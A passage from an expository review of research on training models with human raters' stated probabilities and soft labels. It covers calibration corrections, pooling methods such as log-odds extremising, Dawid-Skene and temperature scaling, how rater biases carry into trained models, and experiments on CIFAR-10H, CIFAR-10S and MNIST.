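The formulas lower a rater's 90% to account for the four options, even if the rater had already allowed for them. They also fail to correct the most overconfident raters. A top rating stays at 100% through every step, whatever the rater's record, because no evidence can change a probability of 100%.

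Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on several kinds of labels. The second dataset has 1,480 articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation, sorted into ten topics. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 100 and gives every class equal weight.

| Training labels | Tweets: F1 | Tweets: ECE | Articles: F1 | Articles: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, votes weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 0.198 | 69.0 | 0.190 |
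| The same with label smoothing | 68.8 | 0.167 | 68.8 | 0.096 |
| Soft labels from stated confidence | 74.5 | 0.106 | 71.1 | 0.096 |
| Soft labels reweighted by agreement | 75.2 | 0.099 | 70.4 | 0.118 |

Stated confidence helped on both datasets. Reweighting by agreement improved results slightly further on the tweets but worsened them on the articles, where raters had fewer items in common and ten topics to choose from. Results varied a lot between data splits, so differences of less than a point in F1 may be due to chance. On the articles, label smoothing achieved the same calibration as the raters' confidence did, without using their doubts about particular items.

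Raters had agreed with high confidence on most of the test items, so the table shows how well the classifiers predict a confident consensus. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method goes wrong when poor raters agree with each other. If two raters misunderstand "hesitant" in the same way and the third reads the guidelines correctly, the method raises the first two raters' confidence and lowers the third's.

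Méndez Méndez and colleagues tested a simpler correction that also doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They rescaled each worker's confidence to a common average and spread, in case some people just use higher numbers than others. This made no significant difference for individual workers.

### Three raters at 70%

After correcting the individual probabilities, a developer still has to combine them. Suppose three raters each say there is a 70% chance that a photograph shows a truck rather than a van. Averaging gives 70%. If trucks and vans are equally common and each rater has independent evidence, the developer should multiply the odds instead. Each rater's odds are 7 to 3, so the combined odds are about 12.7 to 1, or a probability of about 93%.

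Averaging is right if the three raters looked at the same grainy photograph and noticed the same things, because the second and third add no information. If instead one saw the vehicle's outline, another heard its engine and a third read part of its number plate, multiplying is right, provided each rater is calibrated and the clues are independent of one another given what the vehicle is.

The starting odds also matter. If 70% of all the photographs show trucks, three raters who learned nothing from this photograph would each say 70%, and the correct combined probability would still be 70%. A developer who multiplied the raters' odds as if trucks and vans were equally common would count that 70% three times and again get 93%.

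Most cases lie somewhere in between, and a single formula covers the range:

log-odds of the pooled probability = k × average log-odds of the raters

With three raters, k = 1 gives 70% here, k = 1.5 gives 78% and k = 3 gives 93%. Forecasters call using a k above 1 "extremising" because it pushes the pooled probability away from 50%. There are two good reasons to do it. First, when each person holds only part of the available evidence, each is right to be cautious, but the group as a whole knows more than any member. Second, Erev and colleagues' work implies that random errors can make the average of many reports too moderate.

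Tournament forecasters do their own research and so bring different evidence, which favours a large k. Raters who look at the same photograph have mostly the same evidence, which favours a k close to 1. If the same misleading detail makes the group overconfident, k may need to be below 1. The developer can't tell these cases apart from the stated probabilities alone, since three reports of 70% could come from any of them. Fitting k requires checked answers, but far fewer than fitting a separate correction for each rater, because k is a single number.

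### How crowds' answers come out

Most projects collect and pool labels without probabilities. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested the common pooling methods on 39 datasets of human labels, covering images, sentiment and toxic comments among other subjects, and found that the methods err in opposite directions.

Using the majority's vote share as the probability that its answer is right gives underconfident estimates. Suppose ten raters are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and seven of them say "truck" while three say "van". The three votes for "van" cancel three of the votes for "truck", and the remaining four give odds of 7/3 to the fourth power, or a 97% chance of a truck, but the vote share is only 70%. Adding raters doesn't correct the underconfidence, because the vote share settles near 70% even as the right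 answer becomes more certain. Singer and colleagues prove that in a very large crowd the vote share is calibrated only if the raters are, on average, almost always right.

The Dawid-Skene method produces overconfident probabilities. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate how often each rater mistakes a truck for a van or the reverse. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Singer and colleagues prove that the ideal probability under such a model is perfectly calibrated, so the overconfidence must come from real crowds not fitting the model or from errors in the estimated rates. Shared mistakes are a likely cause, as with the ten votes on one grainy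 photograph.

A standard remedy is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 100%. With T = 2, a probability of 97% becomes about 85%. The developer chooses the T that gives the best log score on items with known answers. Singer and colleagues also tried averaging the outputs of majority vote and Dawid-Skene before scaling, so that their opposite errors partly cancel. The table gives average ECE in percentage points and includes CrowdFM, a neural network that learned to pool labels from simulated crowds.

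| Pooling method | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Averaging, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Dawid-Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| CrowdFM | 12.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

For majority vote, the "averaging" column combines two parts vote share with one part Dawid-Skene. This cuts the error from 12.0 to 8.5, but a developer who can run Dawid-Skene would do better to use it alone with temperature scaling, which gives an error of 5.9.

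Temperature scaling does little to improve majority-vote probabilities, partly because the vote share leaves out how many people voted. If raters are right 70% of the time and make independent errors, an answer with two votes out of three has a 70% chance of being right, while an answer with twenty out of thirty is almost certainly right. Both have a vote share of 67%, so no single temperature can correct both.

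These figures are averages over very different tasks, and the best method for one may not suit another. *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift* (Wright and Augenstein, 2025) compared eight ways of making soft labels on four tasks, using test data that differed from the training data. Earlier work had found no method consistently best, so Wright and Augenstein averaged the soft labels from several, and the resulting classifiers gave better uncertainty estimates in most settings. Averaging seems sensible for a developer who has no checked answers to show which method works best.

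### When the crowd is sure and wrong

None of these pooling methods accounts for how confident the raters felt. Confidence-weighted voting, one of UK AISI's open problems, does account for this, but it works only if raters are more confident when they are right.

The psychologist Asher Koriat found that people are more confident when they give the popular answer. On most questions that answer is correct, so more confident people are right more often, and giving their votes more weight helps. On questions that mislead most people, those who answer wrongly tend to be more confident than those who answer correctly. The same objection to confidence-weighted voting appears on Data Skeptic, a podcast on statistics and machine learning, which cites a 2004 study by Prelec and Seung in which the most popular answers to some questions were wrong and were typically given with high confidence.

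When most raters are wrong, giving more weight to their confidence can raise the probability assigned to the wrong answer. Suppose seven out of ten raters wrongly say that potatoes are native to Ireland and are 80% sure, while three say Bolivia and are 65% sure. A plain vote gives Ireland 70%. Weighting each vote by confidence gives Ireland 5.6 against 1.95, or 74%. Multiplying the odds as if the raters were independent gives Ireland more than 99.9%.

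Prelec's method of asking raters to predict other raters' answers can help when the majority is wrong. *Surprising Popularity* explains a rule that picks the answer that more people chose than the group predicted. Suppose 70% of raters say Ireland and 30% say Bolivia. Those who say Ireland might expect 90% of raters to agree with them, while those who say Bolivia may know that Ireland is a common mistake and expect 80% to choose it. The average prediction is then 87% for Ireland and 13% for Bolivia. Because more raters chose Bolivia than predicted, the rule picks it, even though most raters chose Ireland and were more confident in their answer.

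The rule depends on a minority of raters who know the answer and also know that most people get it wrong. A rater who only guesses Bolivia has no reason to expect everyone else to say Ireland. The rule also gives only an answer, so a developer who wanted a probability would still have to check how often surprisingly popular answers are correct.

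## What does a model inherit from a rater's biased probability?

Correction and pooling leave some error in raters' probabilities, and a model trained on them will learn part of it. The model learns the average of the numbers it sees, so errors that go equally in both directions cancel out, but an error that raters share remains however many raters a developer hires.

### Why models learn the average

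Suppose three raters give a 60%, 70% and 80% chance that a photograph shows a truck rather than a van, and a developer trains a model on all three labels. If the model reports a probability f, its average cross-entropy loss is

loss = −0.7 × ln(f) − 0.3 × ln(1 − f)

Only the raters' mean, 70%, appears in this formula. A single label of 70% would give the same loss, which is smallest when f is 70%. Squared error leads to the same answer. If the labels have mean m, then

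average of (f − label)² = (f − m)² + variance of the labels

The model can't change the variance, so it does best by reporting m. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the same holds for every input x:

f(x) = p(x) + b(x)

Here p(x) is how often the answer is true for items that look like x, and b(x) is the raters' average error on those items. Because the model pools similar items, training it on a thousand similar photographs with one rater each works much like training it on one photograph with a thousand raters. Random error can therefore cancel even when a project collects only one label per item.

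When the risk is small, a few answers of 50% that mean "no idea" can still shift the average a long way. Training on absolute error instead would give the median, which a few such answers usually barely move.

### Distortions that one temperature can undo

Suppose all raters are overconfident in the same way, multiplying the log-odds of every answer by 1.5. They report a true 70% as 78% and a true 90% as 96%, and the model learns those figures. Temperature scaling with T = 1.5 divides the log-odds by 1.5, which restores 70% and 90% exactly.

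A single temperature can't correct the distortion if it varies by topic. Suppose raters are calibrated on photographs but report twice the correct log-odds for medical claims. A temperature of 1.5 is then wrong for both, because the correct temperature is 1 for photographs and 2 for medical claims.

| Topic | True frequency | What the model learns | After a temperature of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 70% | 70% | 64% |
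| Medical claims | 70% | 84% | 76% |

Differences between raters do less harm if each rater gets a random share of the items. If half the raters double the log-odds and half are calibrated, the model learns 77% when the true probability is 70%, and 94% when it is 90%. No single temperature corrects both exactly, but a temperature of 1.36 brings each within about a percentage point of the true value. But if the overconfident half labels all the medical claims, the developer again has the problem shown in the table.

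*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) shows how much the right temperature can vary between tasks. Dogah fitted one temperature to hard labels and another to raters' vote shares. The second was about 1.3 times as high as the first for image classifiers, but 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The highest ratio came from a model that got only half its answers right. The second temperature was fitted to the spread of human votes, not the truth, but a developer who corrects for raters' bias could also find that the right temperature varies this much between tasks.

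Temperature scaling leaves 50% at 50%, so it can't correct raters who lean towards one answer, such as moderators who call too many comments toxic. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the items in the right order, but it needs a checked answer for each item. Suppose raters gave five claims 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 95%, and checking showed that the second, fourth and fifth were true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are out of order, so the method averages them, which gives 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. Five claims are far too few, but with thousands the steps become fine enough to be useful.

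Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) used this method in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* to estimate the error rate of the best possible classifier. They proved that the estimate approaches the true rate as items accumulate, if the soft labels are in the right order. One of their tests used CIFAR-10H, whose raters saw photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Taken literally, the votes imply that the best possible classifier would confuse animals with vehicles more often than an existing model, which did so on 0.05% of images. Recalibrated votes gave a much more plausible figure.

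The raters' probabilities are in the wrong order if the distortion varies by topic. In the example above, raters give 84% to a medical claim with a true chance of 70%, which ranks it above a photograph with a true chance of 80% that they rate correctly. Isotonic regression, like temperature scaling, would then need separate checked answers for each topic.

### When votes beat stated probabilities

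A developer could avoid biased probabilities by collecting hard labels. Suppose each label says "truck" with the true probability of 70% and "van" otherwise. One such label is a poor estimate of 70%, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but it has no bias. Suppose stated probabilities are 0.1 too high on average and vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.15. With n raters, the expected squared errors are

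hard labels: 0.21 / n

stated probabilities: 0.1² + 0.15² / n

The table gives the square roots, in percentage points.

| Raters per item | Typical error of hard labels | Typical error of stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 18 |
| 5 | 20 | 12 |
| 19 | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 6 | 10 |

Stated probabilities are better than votes with fewer than about 19 raters, and worse with more. The break-even number is (0.21 − 0.15²) / 0.1², where 0.1 is the bias, so halving the bias to 0.05 raises it to 75 raters.

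The calculation assumes that votes are independent and match the true rate, but real votes often don't. If every rater names the likelier answer, "truck", the vote share is 30 points too high no matter how many raters there are, and stated probabilities are always more accurate. The calculation also assumes that raters' random errors are independent. If the same shadow misleads everyone who looks at a photograph, adding raters doesn't reduce that error, and independent votes that match the true rate need fewer raters to become more accurate than stated probabilities.

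The model also pools similar items, so it averages over more judgments than each item receives. A large project with one rater per item may already be past the break-even point for common kinds of photograph but far short of it for rare ones.

de Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, found a similar crossover in a simulation. They drew points from two overlapping clouds and estimated the centre of one cloud from either hard or soft labels. Exact soft labels did better at every sample size, especially small ones. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the soft labels only, clean hard labels caught up at about 50 points and did better beyond that.

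Random noise should have cancelled as the sample grew. It didn't, probably because de Vries and Thierens cut off the noisy labels at 0% and 100%. A point with a true probability of 0% then gets an average label of about 4%, since the noise can only push it up. This would also explain why the noisy labels did worst when one cloud was rare and most points were therefore close to 0%.

### Simulated bias in trained classifiers

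De Vries and Thierens then tested how biased labels affect classifiers. They built realistic data from 17 public datasets so that they knew the correct class and the correct probability for each item. They distorted the probability of the most likely class in four ways, with random variation in strength. The table shows what their formula does to a true probability of 70% at the strongest setting.

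| Pattern | Meaning | A true 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Overprediction | Too high everywhere | 94% |
| Overextremity | Too close to 0% or 100% | 84% |
| Underextremity | Too close to 50% | 56% |
| Underprediction | Too low everywhere | 46% |

The best classifiers were groups of models trained on soft labels, with their outputs averaged. Under all four patterns, they generally got worse as the distortion grew, but they still separated the classes better than any method trained on hard labels. Methods trained on hard labels often improved under mild distortion before levelling off or getting worse.

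When the data contained little uncertainty, mild overprediction and overextremity brought the soft-label groups' probabilities closer to the correct ones. Averaging many models tends to make their output too moderate, and overly extreme labels may have offset this. A bias in the labels can therefore cancel a bias in the training method, though a developer could hardly rely on this happening.

These results don't contradict the break-even calculation, because the hard labels came from the same distorted probabilities. They also don't show that soft labels protect calibration, because the main measure was AUC, which would not change if outputs rose from 70% to 78% and from 90% to 96% while staying in the same order. On a measure that compared the probabilities themselves, soft labels still did better than hard labels when the data was very uncertain, but only about as well when it was less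 uncertain.

Real labels from medical experts gave a result closer to the averaging rule. The experts used 717 patient records to judge whether each patient had a urinary tract infection, and rated their confidence. The best soft-label methods predicted the experts' diagnoses about as well as hard-label methods did, but reproduced their confidence much better. Nobody knew how often the experts were right, so the experiment can't show whether that confidence was justified.

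### Which raters sound surest

The model's average also depends on who the raters are, because some people state higher probabilities than others regardless of accuracy. Suppose two groups are both right 75% of the time, but one says 80% and the other says 70%. If everyone labels a random share of the items, the average is correct. If the more confident group labels all the medical claims, the model will be too confident about medicine. If a developer pools the raters by multiplying their odds, each vote from the more confident group counts 1.6 times as much as a vote from the other. These effects on a model are inferences, because the studies of group differences tested people, not models trained on their answers.

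Experts are not consistently surer than others. Han and Dunning (2024) quizzed experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment for *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *the overconfidence game*, experts were less overconfident overall, but only because they got more answers right. When they were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts. Weighting by confidence would therefore do little to reduce the influence of experts' mistakes.

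Experts were more cautious in two medical studies. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, expert endoscopists were less confident on average than non-experts. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, trainee doctors got 81% of items right but marked only 64% of their answers as confident. The paper calls this underconfidence, but a doctor who is 75% sure may reasonably not tick "confident", so the 17-point gap doesn't measure the difference between stated probability and accuracy.

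How a developer identifies experts also matters. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) found that real experts were less likely to claim knowledge they didn't have, while people who considered themselves experts were more likely to. A short test is a safer way to select raters than asking them about their expertise.

Gender differences in confidence and calibration depend on the task. In both studies in *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, women were less confident than men on a set of reasoning problems, after adjustment for other variables. But men's and women's calibration curves overlapped on the 500 general knowledge statements in *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults*, and women were more overconfident than men in *How accurate are runners’ prospective predictions of their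 race times?* A correction for gender that improved raters' probabilities on one task could easily make them worse on another.

The evidence on culture is just as mixed. *Cultural Differences in Answerability Judgments* summarises research in which people in China, India and some other Asian countries, but not Japan, were more overconfident than Americans. *Overconfidence is universal?* compared Japanese, Hong Kong Chinese and two groups of Canadians, and found that overconfidence depended heavily on context. Differences in how people use rating scales further complicate the comparison. *Exploring Age-Related Metamemory Differences using Modified Brier Scores and Hierarchical Clustering* cites studies in which Asian and Asian American respondents chose the ends of rating scales less often than others did. Moving a labelling project to another country could therefore change the model's confidence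 even if the items stay the same, but the direction is hard to predict.

### Tired and distressed raters

A rater's accuracy can also change during a project. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) followed individual CIFAR-10H raters through sessions of 200 images. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another passed the attention checks but got worse in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers picked these raters because their changes were clear, so the cases don't show how common such changes are.

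In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three raters gave the same label several times in a row more often as the project went on. Runs averaged 1.4 to 1.5 labels at first and 1.7 to 1.9 near the end. Agreement between raters fell most steeply in the later batches, where two of the three had more long runs. Tiredness is only one possible cause of such changes. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two raters judged whether phrases in research papers were annoying. One rater marked phrases as annoying at a steady rate after an early period. The other's rate rose from 5.6% to 10% on one group of items between batches labelled on different days, with no trend within either batch.

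Careless answers spread probability across the classes rather than cancelling out like ordinary random errors. If 5% of votes are random clicks among ten classes, an image that every attentive rater calls a truck gets 95.5% for "truck", an effect similar to label smoothing. Showing each rater the images in a different random order spreads this effect evenly across the images. If everyone saw them in the same order, the last ones would look more ambiguous than they are, and the model would learn to assign them too little confidence.

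Harsh working conditions might cause a shared bias among raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that distressed raters may come to prefer chatbot replies that offer immediate emotional validation. If distress affects a fraction f of judgments and changes the chance of preferring such a reply by δ in those judgments, the average chance across all judgments changes by f × δ. For example, if distress affects 20% of judgments and raises the chance by 15 percentage points, raters would prefer such a reply 53% of the time instead of 50%.

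More raters would not remove those three points. If the raters work in large teams under similar conditions, they also give the developer less information than the same number of independent raters would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between team members' judgments, give only as much information as 48 independent raters.

RLHF could enlarge the bias, whereas a model trained directly on stated probabilities would inherit it unchanged. The move from 50% to 53% raises the reply's score by 0.12 relative to its rival. Developers use a penalty of weight λ to limit how far the chatbot can move from its starting point. In the idealised case, the higher score multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving that reply rather than its rival by e^(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 if λ is 0.1. All of this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk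 offer no direct evidence that distress changes preference ratings or has affected any trained model.

### When an AI answers first

Raters increasingly work while seeing an AI's answer, and many of them may see the same one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested the effect of seeing AI answers in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. The table shows results when participants were not paid for accuracy.

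| | No AI available | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer (first experiment) | 36% | 6% |
| Answered correctly (third experiment) | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence, 0–100 (third experiment) | 29.6 | 75.9 |

Without the AI, people's average confidence was close to their accuracy. With it, they were overconfident by about 66 points. Paying 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one helped only a little. In the fourth experiment, which reminded people of the payment before every question, those with access to AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, while those without it declined 41% of the time instead of 32%.

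These figures are a worst case, because an assistant that is usually right would improve many answers. They show that raters may stop signalling that they don't know just when that signal is most useful. Raters who copy the same AI also make the same mistake about the turtle, whereas mistakes made from memory tend to differ and partly cancel out. A model trained on the copied labels should learn this shared bias, though the experiments did not train one.

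AI suggestions also affect labels in tasks that have no single right answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 raters assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, some with labels suggested by a language model. Raters who saw suggestions weren't faster, but in the main experiment they were more confident in their answers. They also followed the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. If a developer used that distribution as a record of human disagreement, the training data would partly reflect the language model's suggestions.

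An AI's stated confidence can influence people's own confidence even after they stop working with it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict strangers' incomes in 40 tasks alone, 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, and 40 alone again. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it in the final tasks. Telling them after each task whether they had been right weakened the effect. A developer who wants raters' own probabilities should collect them before the raters see any AI output on that kind of task, since hiding the AI's answer for the current item may not be enough.

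## What has happened when models were trained on raters' uncertainty?

Models trained on raters' doubt learn to reproduce it, as the averaging rule predicts. It is much less clear whether their confidence also comes to match how often they are right, because most experiments score the model against more human labels. A model can do well on such a test by accurately predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The few experiments that scored models against something other than raters' judgments had mixed results, and training on raters' doubt seems to have helped mainly where the model was making many confident mistakes.

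### Fifty-one votes per photograph

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs, 32 pixels wide, in ten categories such as truck, cat and ship. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had 2,571 online workers label 10,000 of these photographs. Each worker chose one category for each of 200 photographs, so every photograph got about 51 votes. The share of votes for each category became the photograph's soft label in a dataset called CIFAR-10H.

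The researchers trained eight kinds of image network on 9,000 photographs at a time, using either the vote shares or the original hard labels. They tested the networks on other photographs, using the labels supplied with them. Training on vote shares raised average accuracy only slightly, from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the least familiar set, where zebras are labeled as horses and gazelles as deer.

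The log score, where lower is better, improved much more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the unfamiliar ones. A model that always gave each of the ten categories 10% would score 2.3. The networks trained on hard labels did worse than that on the unfamiliar photographs, even though they were right about half the time, because they were so confident when they were wrong. Training on vote shares removed much of this overconfidence.

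In a second experiment, the networks were first trained on 50,000 ordinary hard labels and then trained further on different kinds of target. The table gives log scores for one of the networks, DenseNet. "New photographs" are a separate set that other researchers collected to resemble CIFAR-10.

| Targets in the further training | Against raters' votes | Against CIFAR-10 labels | Against labels of new photographs |
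|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Blended photographs ("mixup") | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Average votes for the category | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Votes for each photograph | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Training on vote shares gave the best predictions of raters' votes, but it did slightly worse than training on hard labels when tested on the held-out CIFAR-10 labels. This is probably because the network already recognised these photographs about as well as people did, so learning people's doubts made it less confident than it should have been. The new photographs were harder for the network, and the extra doubt helped on those.

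Much of that help came from category averages rather than from people's reactions to particular photographs. In the "average votes" row, every truck has the same soft label, made from the votes on all trucks. This alone improved the score on new photographs from 0.51 to 0.42, and using each photograph's own votes improved it only slightly more, to 0.40. For another network, PyramidNet, the category averages did better than the individual photographs' votes, scoring 0.32 against 0.35. Mixup, which blends two photographs and their labels in the same proportion, reached 0.43 for DenseNet without using raters' votes.

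Peterson and colleagues also altered photographs slightly to fool the networks. On these photographs, networks trained on votes had log scores roughly half as bad as those trained without them, but only five of the eight classified more photographs correctly. Part of the benefit therefore came from lower confidence in wrong answers.

### Six raters with probabilities

In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) wanted to collect the uncertainty that raters' votes don't record. They recruited 248 people in the United States and had about six of them judge each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, most of which the CIFAR-10H raters had disagreed about. The resulting dataset is called CIFAR-10S.

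Raters named the most probable category and gave it a probability. They could do the same for a second category, and they ticked any categories that the photograph definitely didn't show. If a rater said 70% truck and 20% automobile, and ruled out everything else except ship and airplane, those two got 5% each. If a rater put 100% on one or two categories but forgot to rule out some of the others, the researchers still gave those a small share. They chose its size by testing what worked best in training, so some of the uncertainty in the labels came from the researchers rather than the raters.

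The form also told raters to consider how 100 other online workers would respond. This may have mixed two of the quantities in the truck example, the rater's own confidence and the share of other people the rater expects to agree. A rater who is 60% sure of "truck" but expects nearly everyone to choose it could reasonably write either 60% or close to 100%. The answers were fairly stable. When the same photograph came up again, about 7% of people changed their first choice, and the others changed the probability they gave it by 6 points on average.

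Collins and colleagues then trained three kinds of network on 7,000 photographs, varying the labels of 900 and using hard labels for the rest. They tested the networks on 3,000 other photographs and counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer in CIFAR-10H. Their calibration error is like ECE, except that they squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and then took the square root.

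| Labels for the 900 photographs | Calibration error | Log score against raters' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.277 | 2.03 |
| Uniform labels | 0.203 | 1.60 |
| Votes from about 51 raters | 0.201 | 1.33 |
| Probabilities from about 6 raters | 0.203 | 1.37 |

Probabilities from six raters were about as useful for training as votes from 51. But models trained on uniform labels, a control that presumably gave each of the ten categories 10%, had the same calibration error, even though those labels contained no information about what the photographs showed.

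The control probably worked as a form of label smoothing. The 900 photographs are about 13% of the training set. If a network couldn't distinguish them from the rest, the best probability it could give "truck" for an obvious truck would be about 88%, because 87% of such photographs would have a hard label of 100% truck and the other 13% would have a uniform label of 10% truck. That is enough to reduce overconfidence. The researchers had picked mostly ambiguous photographs, so the uniform labels also carried some information about which photographs were ambiguous.

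In a smaller test against 100 of the CIFAR-10S labels, the uniform control had the lowest calibration error. Collins (2022) offers two explanations in *Improving Machine Learning Systems by Eliciting and Incorporating Additional Human Knowledge*. A model can be nearly always wrong and still be calibrated if its confidence is low enough, and the labels in that test were closer to uniform.

The raters' labels did clearly better than the uniform ones on the log score, which measures how well a network predicts the full distribution of votes. A comparison with ordinary label smoothing gave a similar result. In that comparison, the researchers trained on one randomly chosen rater's label at a time, which improved the results for both kinds of human label. Calibration error was 0.184 with the six raters' probabilities and 0.175 with label smoothing, a difference well within the margin of error.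 The probabilities did better on the log score, at 1.28 against 1.37, though those margins also overlapped. Training on people's uncertainty about particular photographs seems to have helped the networks predict people's votes more than it improved calibration.

### What the probabilities cost

The median time for a CIFAR-10S judgment was 32 seconds, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10H vote. Six raters giving probabilities therefore spent about 192 seconds on a photograph, about twice the 92 seconds that 51 voters spent.

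Simpler labels might work nearly as well. Collins and colleagues discarded the probabilities and split each label equally between the rater's first and second choices. On the main test, this changed the log score from 1.28 to 1.30 and calibration error from 0.184 to 0.180, so the probabilities made almost no difference. They helped a little more on the small CIFAR-10S test. The researchers estimate that six raters would take about 77 seconds in total to name two categories each, less than the 51 votes took.

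The case for probabilities is stronger when raters are scarce. With one rater per photograph, calibration error on the CIFAR-10S test was 0.38 after training on probabilities and 0.45 after training on hard labels, although the margins of error overlap. A company that has only one specialist per item may find probabilities worth the 32 seconds they take to collect.

### Corrected labels or softer labels?

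New raters can improve a dataset by expressing doubt that the old labels left out or by correcting old labels that were wrong. If most of 51 people say that an item labeled "cat" is a dog, a network trained on their votes may improve because of the correction, and a hard label of "dog" might have helped as much.

Pavlovic and colleagues separated these effects using about 3,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and about 2,500 computer-generated ones. They deliberately included many hard images. For each image, an average of six raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9.

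Suppose all six raters say "yes" to 4, two of them also say "unsure" about 9, and every other answer is "no". "Unsure" counts half as much as "yes", so those two raters' labels are each 67% for 4 and 33% for 9. The average over all six is 89% for 4 and 11% for 9. If a rater said "no" to all ten digits, that rater's vote went to an eleventh class for images that aren't digits.

The researchers trained three small networks on each of three kinds of label: the original labels, hard labels from the new majority, and the soft labels. Switching from original to majority labels shows the gain from correction, and switching from majority to soft labels shows the gain from softness, since the most popular answer stays the same. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for LeNet, the most capable of the three networks, with the new majority answer counted as correct.

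| Test images | Gain from corrected labels | Gain from softness |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, raters unanimous | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Handwritten, raters split | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Generated, raters unanimous | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Generated, raters split | +4.4 | +4.4 |

Correcting the labels had no effect for the handwritten digits, since the new majority disagreed with the original label on only about 3% of them. It made a large difference for the generated digits, where the two disagreed on about 33%. Soft labels helped in all four groups. On the handwritten digits, most of these gains were small compared with the variation between training runs, though the gain on split images was statistically significant for the two larger networks.

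The softness of the labels had a larger effect on how closely the network's probabilities matched the raters'. The next table gives LeNet's KL divergence from the soft labels, where zero is a perfect match.

| Training labels | Handwritten, unanimous | Handwritten, split | Generated, unanimous | Generated, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 | 2.21 | 0.53 | 1.61 |
| New majority | 0.18 | 1.66 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
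| Soft | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

On handwritten digits that divided the raters, the divergence fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels. A network can achieve a fall like this just by becoming less confident, without learning much about individual images. Suppose five of six raters see a 4 and one sees a 9. If the network gives 4 a probability of 99.9% and 9 a probability of 0.1%, the divergence is 0.70. If it changes these to 90% and 10%, the divergence drops to 0.02, even though the raters' figures are 83% and 17%.

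The soft labels seem to have lowered the network's confidence roughly on the digits that warranted it. LeNet's divergence on the unanimous digits stayed at 0.18, whereas it should have risen if the network had become less confident about everything. Label smoothing would lower a network's confidence too, but the comparison didn't include it. The soft labels also made results more consistent across training runs. These results came from about six raters per image, far fewer than the 51 in CIFAR-10H.

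### When a model supplies the doubt

A network made each generated digit by blending two digits into an ambiguous image, and an existing digit classifier supplied the probabilities for its soft label. These labels cost almost nothing, so a developer would like to know whether they can replace raters.

Pavlovic and colleagues compared each network's confidence about an image late in training with the share of raters who had been unsure about it. For their two-layer network, the correlation was −0.72 after training on human soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with the classifier's labels. A strong negative correlation is desirable because it means the network was less confident about images that more raters were unsure about. However, the network was trained on these same images, so the −0.72 partly shows that it had fitted its labels.

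Which training labels produced the more accurate network depended on whose answers counted as correct in the test. LeNet's accuracy on generated images that the raters disagreed about was as follows.

| Training labels | Marked by the classifier's labels | Marked by the raters' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's soft labels | 88% | 56% |
| Raters' soft labels | 59% | 65% |

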